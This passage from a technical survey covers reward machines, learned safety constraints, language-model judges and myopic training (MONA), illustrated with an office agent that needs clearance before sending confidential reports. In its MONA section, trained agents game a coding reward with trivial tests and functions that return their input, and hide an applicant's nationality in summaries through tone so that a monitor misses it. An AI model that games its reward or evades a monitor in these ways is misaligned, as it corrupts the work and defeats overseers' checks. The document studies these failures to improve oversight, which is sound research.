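Often the only record is a set of finished jobs, each marked acceptable or unacceptable. Step-by-step approval requires knowing which step was at fault, and the marks don't show this.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, Low and Kumar (2024) trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a history one step at a time and carries a summary of it forward. At each step the network outputs the logarithm of the probability that the step is safe. The sum of these outputs is the score for the whole history, so one very negative output is enough to mark the history as unsafe. They tested rules that depend on the recent past, such as keeping a simulated walking robot's average speed over the last 50 steps below a limit, or letting a simulated car spend at most 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safety zone.

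The network classified 97–99% of histories correctly, and agents trained on its scores learned to follow the rules while still earning good rewards. Agents that could not see the network's summary did worse on three of the tasks, for the same reason that a policy needs the machine state as an input. But a script that already contained the rule labelled all the training data, about 400,000 histories per task, which is more verdicts than anyone could collect from a reviewer.

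Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, need far fewer. Their method assumes that a violation is permanent, so that later good behaviour cannot undo it. Let pₜ be the estimated probability that no violation has occurred by step t. The credit for a step is the factor by which it changes this probability:

c₀ = p₀, and cₜ = pₜ / pₜ₋₁ for every later step

Multiplying all the credits gives back the probability for the whole history, because everything else cancels:

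p_T = c₀ × c₁ × … × c_T

A recurrent network produces the credits, each between 0 and 1, and training adjusts them until their product agrees with the verdicts. A credit near 1 means that the step made little difference, and a credit near 0 means that the step probably caused the violation. The cost of a step is −log cₜ. Here is how this might look for an agent that reads a confidential file, checks a calendar and sends a report, with invented probabilities:

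| Step | No violation so far | Credit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| read | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| check calendar | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| send | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.97 |

The penalties add up to 3.00, which is −log 0.05. The send accounts for almost all of that total, even though the only verdict was that the job as a whole was unacceptable.

The designer then chooses what share of runs must be acceptable, usually 90%. Standard methods for constrained training work with sums rather than products, so Low and colleagues instead require the expected total cost to stay below −log 0.9, about 0.105. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so any policy that meets the new condition also meets the original one, according to the network's estimates. The new condition can be much stricter. If acceptable runs have zero cost and each leak adds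 3.00, the agent may leak in only about one run in 28, whereas the original condition allowed about one in ten.

They tested the method on 12 simulated robot tasks in which the agent had to move fast without exceeding a speed limit or leaving a marked area. The hidden rule allowed at most 25 offending steps per run. With the method, the average number of offending steps stayed below 25 on all 12 tasks. A simpler network with the same information stayed below 25 on only five, and it averaged 284 on one task, a hopping robot. A standard algorithm that could see the true costs and the 25-step limit stayed within that limit on only seven, because such algorithms tend to oscillate around it. The method's caution reduced the reward on some tasks. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the reward was about 21% lower than with the algorithm that saw the true costs.

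The method used about 2,600 to 8,800 labelled histories per task during training, plus an initial set from an existing dataset. With a budget of 1,000 labels, the averages still stayed below the limit on all 12 tasks, though rewards usually fell. To save labels, the program picks the histories for which the network's cost estimate is most uncertain.

These results depend on more detailed verdicts than "this job was unacceptable". In the main experiments, each run was labelled every five or every twenty steps with whether a violation had occurred so far. Since violations are permanent, a reviewer would only have to identify the two checkpoints between which the first one happened, but she would still have to look through the run to do so. With only one verdict at the end of each run and 5,000 labelled runs, agents exceeded the limit on two of the four tasks tested, averaging about 51 offending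 steps on one of them.

Wrong labels caused problems too. Low and colleagues flipped a share of the labels on four tasks, each with 1,000 labelled histories. They describe the method as robust to moderate noise, which is fair for three of the tasks, where the agent stayed below the limit with up to 10% of labels wrong. But the hopping robot went from 18 offending steps to 34 with 5% of labels wrong, which is not an unusual error rate for an overseer, and to 49 with 20% wrong.

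They also ran a small study with a human annotator, who marked whether HalfCheetah fell over within 150 steps. After 100 labels per training run, their agents stayed upright in 67% of test runs, compared with 50% for the best alternative. Each method had only 30 test runs, so the difference is 20 successes against 15, which is weak evidence that their method is better.

None of these benchmarks tests the order of events, because the network has to count offending steps and their order doesn't change the count. Low and Kumar's moving averages are closer to the office rule because old events stop mattering, but the order of events within the window still has no effect. A recurrent network can in principle learn that "read, clear" differs from "clear, read", but whether it would learn this from a few thousand verdicts is an open question.

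Trouble is also likely in an office, because the network learns to penalize whatever tends to occur in rejected histories and seldom in accepted ones. Early in training, an agent that hardly ever asks for clearance will leak after most of its reads of confidential files, so the network may penalize the reads. An overseer who used these penalties would then teach the agent to avoid confidential files altogether. Verdicts at checkpoints and more examples of reads followed by clearance would help.

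The other difficulty is that some rules allow a violation to be repaired later. If every read must eventually be followed by a log entry, a history can be unacceptable now and acceptable ten minutes later. The probabilities pₜ can only go down, so they cannot represent this change, and the method therefore suits prohibitions much better than obligations.

Finally, the result is hard to inspect. The network's summary plays the same role as a machine state, but it is a list of unlabeled numbers. Low and colleagues say the credits are useful training signals but do not necessarily recover the true costs.

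### Having a language model write the machine

A firm that cannot write its rule as a formula can usually describe it in words. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) gives a foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as GPT-4o) an English description of a task and a picture of the environment. The model writes a reward machine, Python code for the event detector, and a short English instruction for each machine state. A second model criticises the draft and the first revises it, over several rounds. A person may approve the result or send it back with corrections.

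GPT-4o wrote the machines for most of the experiments. In three difficult grid puzzles, where an agent had to find keys, move obstacles and unlock doors in the right order, agents trained with these machines earned nearly the maximum reward. Agents trained without them made no progress, and neither did a language model that tried to solve the puzzles directly. In a game modeled on Minecraft, an agent learned to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond when trained with a machine, while an agent rewarded only for the diamond made almost no progress. GPT-4o is far behind current models, so these results probably understate how well a model can now write these machines.

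Creus Castanver and colleagues also had open models of various sizes write machines for 1,000 tasks. Larger models made fewer errors, and some models were better at one part of the job than the other, such as Mistral-Small, which was better at writing valid machines than correct detector code. Another language model graded the drafts, so the scores measure how often it marked a draft as correct, and those marks could be wrong.

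These successes provide little evidence about whether a language model can draft a safety rule. The machines mostly describe steps towards a goal, and the agents also kept the environment's own reward for reaching it. A bad machine would therefore show up as an agent that fails to learn. But if a model left out the requirement to obtain a new clearance after a second read, the success rate would not reveal the omission, because training would go smoothly and the agent would send more reports than before.

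A better check is to have two models draft the machine independently. If the drafts differ, a standard algorithm can find the shortest history on which they disagree, and the reviewer only has to judge that history. She might see "read, clear, read, send", which one draft accepts and the other refuses. This is much easier than reading two machines, though it won't catch a mistake that both drafts share.

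The event detector is often the harder part. The detectors in *ARM-FM* are programs that read the internal state of a simulated world, and a robot with a camera has no such access. Detection is easier for an office agent because its tool calls leave a log, which code can check to see which file the agent opened. Whether a reviewer's message counts as clearance is harder to check in code.

In *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the events and the machine, and a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, detects which events have occurred from images of the environment. The paper contrasts this with *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), which learns its event detector from recorded runs that people must label by hand. It reports higher success rates than earlier methods that get rewards from vision-language models in all three of its tests: grid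 navigation, robotic manipulation and collecting objects in a 3D world.

A vision-language model sometimes reports events that didn't happen, so Parac and colleagues keep a probability for each machine state instead of choosing one. Suppose a read is waiting and the model reports a clearance. If real clearances occur at 10% of such steps, and the model detects 90% of them but also reports one at 5% of the other steps, the probability that the read is now cleared is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or two thirds. They estimate the error rates by comparing the model's reports with the correct labels on some of the recorded runs, so someone still has to supply those labels.

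The method also has the language model write physical constraints into the reward machine. For example, a drawer must be unlocked before it can be opened, so the machine does not advance if a detector mistakenly reports that a locked drawer is open. Such constraints are sensible for physical facts but risky for rules of conduct. If the language model wrote "reports go out only after clearance" as a fact about the office, the method would discount evidence of an improper send as a probable detector error, even though this is the event the firm wants to catch.

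### Giving a judge the whole transcript

A language model can read English rules and recognise events, so the firm may not need to build a reward machine. It could instead give a judge model its policy and the agent's full transcript at every step, and ask for a score.

The main advantage of a judge that reads the transcript is that it can cover cases nobody specified in advance. Suppose the agent never opens the payroll file but asks a colleague's assistant program to summarise it. If nobody defined this as an event, a reward machine stays in "nothing read" and approves sending the report. The judge may well detect that the report contains salaries. It can also allow for unwritten exceptions, such as a client who has already agreed to publication.

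With a judge model, the firm loses the ability to inspect the memory. When a reward machine rejects a send, the reviewer can see that the machine was in "read, not cleared" and find the step that put it there. She can also list every short history the machine accepts, or check that a new version differs from the old one only where she intended. She can only test a judge model by trying examples. The judge can write an explanation of its score, but that explanation may not describe what determined the score.

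Such judges may also fail to keep track of order reliably. Parac and colleagues note that vision-language models scoring a sequence of images can give an image a higher score simply because it comes later, whether or not the agent has made progress. This is one of their reasons for letting a machine track the task while the model looks at single images. A judge reading an office transcript might make a similar mistake and approve a late send because the job looks nearly finished. This is only a guess, because images and transcripts differ, but a firm could easily test it by taking transcripts with the same steps in two orders, such as "read, clear, send" and "clear, read, send", inserting hundreds of irrelevant steps, and checking how often the judge still tells them apart.

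The division of labour that Parac and colleagues use would also work in the office. A language model would answer a narrow question about each step, such as whether it exposed confidential material, and a machine would store the answers. The assistant program's summary of the payroll file would then count as a read, because the question is about exposure, not opening files. This setup would still miss kinds of events that nobody has asked about. To find these, the firm could have a judge read a sample of full transcripts and send every disagreement with the machine to the reviewer. Whenever she sides with the judge, she has found either a counterexample that automaton learning can use to correct the machine or an event missing from the list.

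## Training an agent on a reward machine

The usual way to train an agent on a reward machine's rewards is full-horizon training, which credits each action with all the discounted rewards that follow it. The standard methods for reward machines rely on this kind of credit, but the approval-based training that Farquhar and colleagues propose does not use it.

### Learning on the product process

The simplest method in the work of Toro Icarte and colleagues is ordinary Q-learning on the product process. The agent keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the best return it can get after taking action a in environment state s and machine state u. After each step it moves this estimate part of the way towards

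r + γ maxₐ′ q(s′, u′, a′)

which is the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The estimates converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every pair of states.

Suppose the office agent starts with all estimates at 0 and repeats the episode "read, clear, send" under the five-state machine from earlier. To keep the arithmetic short, we ignore the environment state and set each estimate directly to its target.

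| After episode | read in u0 | clear in u1 | send in u2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 2.2 | 3 |

Credit for the send's reward moves back one step per episode until it reaches the read. After the first episode, asking for clearance appears only to lower the reward, and an agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would stop asking. The agent therefore has to explore. In the grid experiments described below, it took a random action 10% of the time.

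### Replaying each step in every machine state

Q-learning on the product process treats the machine as a black box. But the designer has the machine's full transition table, and can work out what any step would have earned in a different machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues call the resulting method counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After each real step from s to s′, the program goes through every machine state ū, looks up the next machine state and the reward, and gives the learner all of these experiences at once:

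⟨s, ū, a, reward from ū, s′, next machine state from ū⟩ for every ū in U

Suppose the office agent has read nothing and sends the lunch menu, earning +1. The program adds two more experiences, in which the same send would have earned −10 from u1 and +3 from u2. The agent thus learns the penalty for a leak without leaking anything. It also learns that a send after clearance is worth 3, so the first time it obtains clearance, its estimate for obtaining clearance immediately becomes 2.2.

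The office environment moves from s to s′ with the same probability whatever the machine state u is, so each invented experience is a fair sample of what would have happened with that u. Q-learning with CRM therefore still converges to an optimal policy. But the learner must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from steps its current policy did not choose.

This causes a difficulty for language-model agents if the environment state is the whole transcript. The transcript then already determines the machine state, so a replay pairs a transcript in which the agent read nothing with the machine state "read, not cleared", a combination that never occurs. Training on it might be harmless, or it might teach the agent to rely on the machine state and ignore the transcript. CRM also needs one update per machine state, which takes little computation with five states but a lot with the 1,024 states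 of the firm with ten clients.

### Splitting the job into subtasks

Hierarchical learning uses the machine as a list of subtasks. For each pair of connected machine states, the agent learns a separate policy, called an option, which is trained to move the machine from the first state to the second. The option receives the machine's usual reward plus a bonus for reaching the second state. A higher-level policy picks which option to run next and learns from the machine's rewards alone. In the office, one option would take the machine from "read, not cleared" to "read and cleared". The designer can leave out options that end badly, such as the one from u1 to uX, as Toro Icarte and colleagues did in their experiments.

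An agent often learns quickly with this method, because each subtask is short and has its own bonus. But it can settle on a bad policy, since each option is trained to finish as soon as possible, regardless of what follows. In one example, a robot must bring coffee to an office. The option for fetching coffee goes to the nearest coffee machine, even when using one slightly further away would make the whole trip shorter. An office agent might likewise pick the fastest reviewer, even if that reviewer's changes would greatly delay sending the report.

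### Shaping the reward

The last method changes the rewards themselves. Someone who wants faster learning might pay a small bonus for each clearance, but the agent could then read and clear in circles and collect the bonus on every lap. Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for each step

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this addition leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever Φ is. To see why, add up the shaping terms over n steps, with the usual discounting:

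[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes to its first and last terms. If the agent goes round a cycle, sₙ = s₀, and the total without discounting is zero. With discounting it is −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s₀), which depends on where the cycle starts and how many steps it takes, but not on the route. The agent would get the same total by staying in s₀ for that many steps. Over an episode that ends in a state of potential zero, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so shaping shifts the returns of all policies from s₀ by the same amount and cannot change their ranking.

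Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials from the machine by treating it as a small decision process in which the agent can trigger any event at will. They find the value of each machine state by value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. For the office machine, with one event per step, the terminal states get 0 and the other states get the same values that Q-learning reached above (3 for u2, 2.2 for u1 and 1.98 for u0).

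Suppose we use these values as potentials. An agent in u1 that obtains clearance and then reads another file returns to u1. The two shaping terms are 0.9 × 3 − 2.2 = 0.5 and 0.9 × 2.2 − 3 = −1.02, for a discounted total of −0.42. Waiting in u1 for two steps gives −0.22 each time, for the same discounted total. Once shaping is added to the machine's own rewards, the best event in every state has a reward of exactly 0 and every other event has a negative reward. The reward for a single step therefore already reflects what comes later, which makes shaping a natural candidate for the approval signal.

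Toro Icarte and colleagues use the opposite sign, setting each potential to minus the value. This produces some odd-looking rewards but leaves the best policy unchanged. In their example, a robot earns 1 for bringing coffee to the office without breaking any decorations on the way. With shaping, it earns 0.09 for each step it waits before getting coffee, 0 for the step on which it gets the coffee, and 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has coffee. Waiting forever is also worth 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 0.9, and so is the shaping along a successful delivery. The delivery earns the real reward of 1 as well, so it is still the best option. The theorem doesn't cover how fast the agent finds the best policy, and an agent that has not yet learned the later values could easily favor breaking decorations.

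Because the shaping terms telescope, all terminal states need the same potential. Otherwise the total shaping reward would depend on how the episode ended. A designer who wants to punish a leak therefore has to use the machine's own rewards, such as the −10, rather than give uX a low potential. An episode that stops at a time limit needs similar care, because the last potential remains in the sum.

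### What the experiments found

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested all these methods in four settings. The first was a small office grid with four tasks, such as delivering coffee and mail without breaking a decoration. Each method had 60 runs there. The second was a grid modeled on Minecraft, with ten tasks on ten random maps. In the third, a ball had to touch other moving balls in a given order of colours, and a neural network replaced the table of estimates. The fourth was HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, with 20 runs per method.

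CRM and hierarchical learning beat plain learning on the product process in every experiment. CRM reached the best final policies in all but one experiment. Hierarchical learning usually improved faster at first but levelled off at a worse policy. In one HalfCheetah task, the robot had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points as many times as possible. It completed about nine laps with CRM. With hierarchical learning it completed about six, because each option ran at full speed to the next point and overshot it. Plain learning was still no better than random after 30 million steps.

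The exception was a HalfCheetah task designed to suit hierarchical learning, in which the robot had to pass four markers and was rewarded only on reaching a fifth. Replaying a step in other machine states rarely produced a reward in this task. The hierarchical agent reached the fifth marker in under 90 steps, while CRM took 120 in some runs and was unreliable in the rest.

Shaping helped Q-learning and CRM on the grids, but it made hierarchical learning worse there and did not help in the continuous settings. The reversed sign may have contributed to this.

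CRM and hierarchical learning need fewer steps in the environment than plain Q-learning, but more computing. On the ten Minecraft tasks together, an average run took 1.3 minutes with plain Q-learning, 49 with CRM and 62 with hierarchical learning. The extra computing is worthwhile when each step in the environment is slow or expensive, as it is when a person has to judge it.

Aronis, Dastani and colleagues (2026) later extended CRM to agents with several goals in *Leveraging Reward Machines for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They give each objective its own machine and run the machines side by side, so that each step returns a list of rewards instead of one number. A firm could then score "reports delivered" and "rules followed" separately and decide later how to weigh them. The researchers report that CRM consistently sped up learning across a series of simple tasks.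 However, the environment state and machine state together may no longer be enough for the best decisions, since some of the best trade-offs require a policy that depends on the full history.

### How many steps learning takes

Theorists measure the cost of learning by regret, the total return an agent loses because it does not yet follow the optimal policy. For K episodes it is

Regret(K) = Σₖ [ V*(sₖ) − V^πₖ(sₖ) ]

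where sₖ is the starting state of episode k, V* is the best expected return from there, and V^πₖ is the expected return of the policy the agent used in that episode.

Lin and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, prove a bound for machines whose transitions can be random. In the office, for instance, a request for clearance might fail one time in ten for reasons outside the environment state. Their algorithm has, with high probability, a regret of at most

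Õ( √(HOAT) + H²O²A^(3/2) + H√T )

H is the number of steps in an episode, O the number of environment states, A the number of actions, and T the total number of steps over all episodes. The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The bound also covers deterministic reward machines, which are a special case, and improves on the earlier bounds for them by a factor of at least √H.

The number of machine states, Q, affects the bound only through one of the logarithms that the formula omits, ln(6QOAT/δ), where δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. An algorithm that ignored the machine's structure and treated the product process as one large environment could not guarantee regret below order √(HQOAT). For the firm with ten clients, Q is 1,024, so this regret would be about 32 times larger.

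The reason is the same as for CRM. Lin and Zhang assume that the learner has the machine, so it only has to estimate the environment's transitions. Each real step improves that estimate for all machine states at once. In their experiments, the advantage over earlier methods was small in the smallest environment and grew with larger environments and longer episodes.

The bound describes a rate of growth but is useless for forecasting, because the first term dominates only once T reaches about H³O³A². For a toy office with 10 steps per episode, 100 states and 5 actions, that is 25 billion steps.

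Lin and Zhang also have a result that applies when a firm has not yet settled on its rules. An agent can explore without any reward, and the data it collects are enough to compute a near-optimal policy for any history-dependent reward, given a good planning algorithm for that reward. However, the number of episodes it needs grows with the fifth power of O.

If nobody knows how the machine moves, its size matters again. Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, study agents that run forever and can see the machine's current state but must learn its transition probabilities. One of their bounds grows with

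D√((Q²E + O²A)T)

where E is the largest number of event sets that matter in any one machine state. D is the diameter of the product process, roughly the expected time to get between the two states that are hardest to connect. The cost of learning the machine (Q²E) is added to the cost of learning the environment (O²A). A comparable algorithm that ignores the structure has D√(Q²O²AT), in which the two sizes multiply. For deterministic machines, Bourel and colleagues replace D with a smaller measure of how well connected the process is, which in some cases is proportional to D/Q.

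### Rules without a deadline

These guarantees concern rewards. Maximising the probability of satisfying a temporal-logic formula over an endless run is much harder. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that no algorithm can guarantee finding a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after a number of steps that depends only on the size of the environment and the accuracy required, unless the formula is finite-horizon. A formula is finite-horizon if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true.

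Yang and colleagues' argument uses two small environments. In the first, each attempt at action 1 leads from the starting state to a goal with probability p, and each attempt at action 2 leads to a trap with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. In the second environment, the actions are swapped. An agent that wants to reach the goal eventually should always pick the action that leads there, and will then succeed with certainty. But until it has seen something happen, it can only guess which environment it is in. If p is one in a billion, it has about a 0.1% chance of seeing anything in a million attempts. For any number of attempts, p can be so small that the agent will probably still be guessing. The same argument applies to the objective "never enter the trap", and Yang and colleagues build a similar pair of environments for every formula that is not finite-horizon.

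The office rule has the form "always", so the result covers it when the agent works forever. The result does not apply to jobs with a known maximum length, because whether the agent obeyed is known by the last step. Discounting also avoids the problem, but only by turning "never" into a finite penalty. An agent that never discovers a one-in-a-billion chance of a leak is then still nearly optimal, so discounting gives little assurance to a firm that really means "never". Yang and colleagues list two other options, which are to make assumptions about the environment or to accept a confidence interval that may be too wide to be useful. In the example, it would be enough to know that p is at least one in a thousand.

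### Does an agent learn a state it never sees?

All the methods of Toro Icarte and colleagues give the policy the machine state as an input. A firm might prefer to hide the machine and hope that the agent infers the rule from its rewards. In a July preprint, *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) tests whether agents do this.

Each task is a finite automaton that reads a sequence of symbols. At each step, with probability one half, the agent picks the next symbol; otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the automaton's state. Its reward is 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state and 0 if not. In the parity task, for example, the reward is 1 if the sequence contains an even number of 1s.

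Because the automaton is known, Allchin can calculate the best achievable success rate by working backwards from the last step. For parity, this is 75%, because an agent that has kept count always wins if it controls the last symbol and wins half the time if it doesn't. Dividing an agent's success rate by the best achievable rate gives a score where 1 is optimal. Random play wins 50% of the time, so it scores 0.67.

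The second measurement is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the automaton's true state from the agent's internal activations. If the probe does no better than always guessing the most common state, the agent has probably not represented the state in any easily readable form. As a control, the same kind of recurrent network was trained directly on the correct states and learned to track them perfectly, so a failed probe indicates a problem with the agent's training rather than the network's capacity.

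The training algorithm made a large difference. With A2C, a fairly weak method, agents on the parity task scored 0.66, no better than random play, and the probe was only 1 percentage point better than guessing. With PPO, a stronger method, they scored about 0.8, and the probe was 13 to 20 points better than guessing. Five times as much A2C training raised the score from 0.51 to 0.95 on a task that required counting in threes, but had no effect on parity.

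Shaping worked better than either change. When Allchin used the best achievable success rate from each hidden state as that state's potential, the probe's advantage rose to 30 points on parity and 35 on counting in threes. This was about as good as training the network to name the state directly. Only the program that computed the rewards used the state, so the agent still never saw it. A firm with a reward machine always has the state available for shaping.

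The structure of the task also mattered, with agents failing more often on permutation automata. In these automata, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state, so no input erases the effect of earlier ones. Parity is an example, because a 1 swaps odd and even and a 0 leaves them unchanged. Allchin trained agents with PPO on 153 randomly generated automata with three to seven states, and counted a failure when the probe closed less than half the gap between guessing and a perfect score. Agents failed on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and on 20 of the 50 others. The result held with a more powerful probe and with other thresholds.

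A possible explanation is that random symbols hide the effect of early actions. In parity, a single later random symbol makes odd and even equally likely, so the final reward carries no information about the agent's earlier actions. Allchin proves a version of this only for policies that do not react to later symbols, and presents it as a possible mechanism.

The office rule is on the easier side of this divide. From either state, a read leads to "a read is waiting" and a clearance leads to "nothing waiting", so the agent only has to remember which of the two happened last. The rule that every second report needs an auditor's signature is a permutation automaton, and an agent trained on reward alone might well fail to keep count. Allchin also extracted automata from seven real process logs, including procurement, loan applications and building permits. None was a permutation automaton, and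 agents learned all of them. But the automata were simplified versions of the real workflows, and five had only two states.

Agents rarely earned high reward when the probe could not read the hidden state, scoring at least 0.85 on only two of the 106 automata where it failed. A firm would therefore usually notice from a low score that something was wrong, but could not tell from the score what the problem was. In one task, the agent scored only 0.41 even though the probe could read the state well, so the agent had the information but did not act well on it.

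Allchin repeated some of this with small Qwen2.5 language models, which received each step as text and had to answer with one symbol, without written reasoning. The untrained models already represented part of the state over short sequences. Over longer ones, even direct training on the right answers recovered little of it. On tasks that required counting in threes or more, recovery fell from 48–62% at 8 steps to 13–25% at 24, and larger models did no better. In one set of six reinforcement learning runs, five briefly came close to the best possible score, but four of those then dropped below the score of random play. No run had both high reward and a failed probe.

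Allchin calls this part a feasibility check, and it provides little evidence about current agents. The models date from 2024 and have at most 14 billion parameters, and an agent that can write notes to itself could keep a running count. The rewards were also sparser than a reward machine's usually are, because the agent learned only at the end whether it had succeeded.

### Showing or hiding the machine state

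Aronis and colleagues argue, as Toro Icarte and colleagues did before them, that there is no need to hide the reward's structure from an agent, because a person wrote the reward, even though the environment's behavior is unknown. This is hard to dispute if the goal is good performance. An agent that sees the machine state can use CRM, doesn't have to infer the state from reward, and can follow the rule even after the relevant read has dropped out of its transcript.

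The agent may not need to see the true state at every step. In one of Allchin's experiments, agents that had to count in fives scored only 0.50. An extra signal then showed them the true state on about one step in ten and random noise on the rest. This alone raised the score to 0.90.

The argument for hiding the state is that an agent that sees it may learn to obey the display instead of the intended rule. Suppose the firm displays "clearance needed: yes" or "no" at every step, and the event detector occasionally misses a read. The display predicts the reward for a send perfectly, even when it is wrong, so the agent has no reason to learn anything else. It may send a confidential report whenever the display says "no", even if its own transcript shows the read. Hiding the display doesn't change the reward for that send, but the agent then has to rely on the events themselves. If the detector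 rarely fails, remembering its own reads is the easiest way for the agent to predict its rewards. Such an agent is more likely to learn the rule the firm meant, and it has more trouble noticing when the machine is mistaken.

Shaping is a compromise that uses the machine state to set rewards but hides it from the agent. This seems better for a rule like the office rule when the job fits in the transcript. The agent probably needs to see the state if the rule involves counting or the job is too long for the transcript.

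A firm that does show the agent the state can check what the agent has learned. It can run test jobs in which the agent reads a confidential file, set the display to "no clearance needed", and count how often the agent sends the report without clearance.

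## Turning the machine into step-by-step approval

The training methods described so far pass credit backwards. An agent learns to ask for clearance because the reward for a later send gradually raises its estimate of the value of asking. Myopic training deliberately prevents this by giving each step credit that doesn't depend on anything that happens afterwards. A firm that wants to use its reward machine in myopic training therefore has to make the approval it gives at the time of asking reflect why asking is worthwhile.

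### How MONA scores a step

MONA is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a method that Farquhar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximise its return. Myopic training keeps only the first term, the reward r(s, a) for the current step. An agent trained this way has no reason to do anything that pays off later, so MONA adds a term for the future:

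rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the foresight approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects.

The method needs no new learning algorithm. After the agent finishes a batch of episodes, the program splits them into single steps, adds the foresight approval to each step's reward, and runs the usual update as if every step were a complete episode. For an office agent, a natural step is one tool call. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to keep steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. An approver with a reward machine has another reason to want small steps. If one step could both read a file and send it, the approver would have to look inside the step to find out which happened first.

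A MONA agent can still carry out long plans. It will read, obtain clearance and send if each step earns approval at the time. But it loses the incentive to learn plans whose purpose the overseer cannot see, including good ones. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to produce with MONA. They therefore did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and proposed it for future agents whose strategies people can no longer check.

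The MONA paper names Christiano's approval-directed agents (2014) as a forerunner. Such an agent would estimate how highly its overseer would rate each available action if she thought about it at length, then take the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer only has to judge actions, which is easier than specifying a goal for the agent to pursue by any means. Christiano also expected mistakes to do less harm. If the overseer rates carelessly, the agent should become listless, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against her. MONA turns this proposal into a training objective that researchers can test.

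Approval can come from many sources, such as a hand-written function, a model of human preferences, an AI system that applies written principles, or a prediction market. Farquhar and colleagues' main restriction is that approval should not depend on what the action turns out to cause. In the safest version, the overseer judges whether the step would help her if she had to finish the job herself. They expect a looser standard to be right in most cases, where she judges how useful the step is given that the agent will carry on from there, without watching what it does next. If she instead calculated approval from the rewards that actually followed, she would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning.

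### Two experiments with language models

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on two tasks with two steps each, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024. In both tasks, they compared MONA with ordinary training on the same rewards. The only difference was whether the first step also received credit for the second step's reward.

In the test-writing task, the model first wrote ten tests for a Python problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash gave each test 1 point if it was both valid and correct, 0.3 if it was only one of these, and 0 otherwise. This rater did not check how well the tests covered the problem. The reward for the code was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The test reward had a tenth of the weight of the code reward, so under ordinary training most of the credit for the tests came from whether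 the later code passed them.

The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds. Because Gemini was already good at such problems, they told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, which left room for training to improve it. They acknowledge that this probably affected learning in subtle ways.

Both agents were writing better code after 300 to 400 training steps, but by about 500 steps the ordinary agent was cheating. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with a list already in order, and then submitted a function that returned its input unchanged. Leaving out the call to the sorting function also saved eight characters, which raised its reward by 0.016. Later it settled on code that returned a constant. The MONA agent earned less of the measured reward but did better on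 high-quality tests that neither agent saw.

In the other task, the model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. A monitor could subtract up to 1 point if the summary mentioned or hinted at nationality. A decision earned +1 if it matched the label in the data and −1 otherwise. The labels matched the applicant's finances 70% of the time, but the researchers had made every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected one English. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and a higher average meant that the summaries were revealing nationality.

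Across five seeds each, the ordinary agent scored well above 0.4 and MONA scored about 0.4. The monitor detected almost nothing in either case, with average penalties below 0.002. The ordinary agent had learned to hint at nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English. To confirm this, the researchers switched only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while MONA's did not change.

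These are clean comparisons, and the loan result is striking because the monitor read the whole summary and still missed the code. But they provide little evidence about foresight approval. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results were much the same. Apparently the short horizon produced the result, and the approval for the summary had very little effect. Neither task required the agent to accept a lower score now for something better later, since valid tests earned their own reward and a neutral summary carried no penalty. In the office, asking for clearance carries a penalty of 0.5 and brings a benefit only at the next step, so an agent without good foresight approval would never ask for it.

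### What good foresight makes possible

How much does an agent lose by looking only one step ahead? Farquhar and colleagues prove that it need not lose anything if the approval is good enough. Write V_π(s) for the expected return from state s when following some policy π, and suppose that the foresight approval for an action is exactly the discounted value of the state it leads to:

rᴬ(s, a) = γ E[V_π(s′)]

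A MONA agent then picks the action that maximises rᴵ(s, a) + γ E[V_π(s′)], which is the return from taking a now and following π afterwards.

If π is an optimal policy, this expression is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. An agent that maximises it in every state then acts optimally without planning ahead, because the approval already accounts for future rewards.

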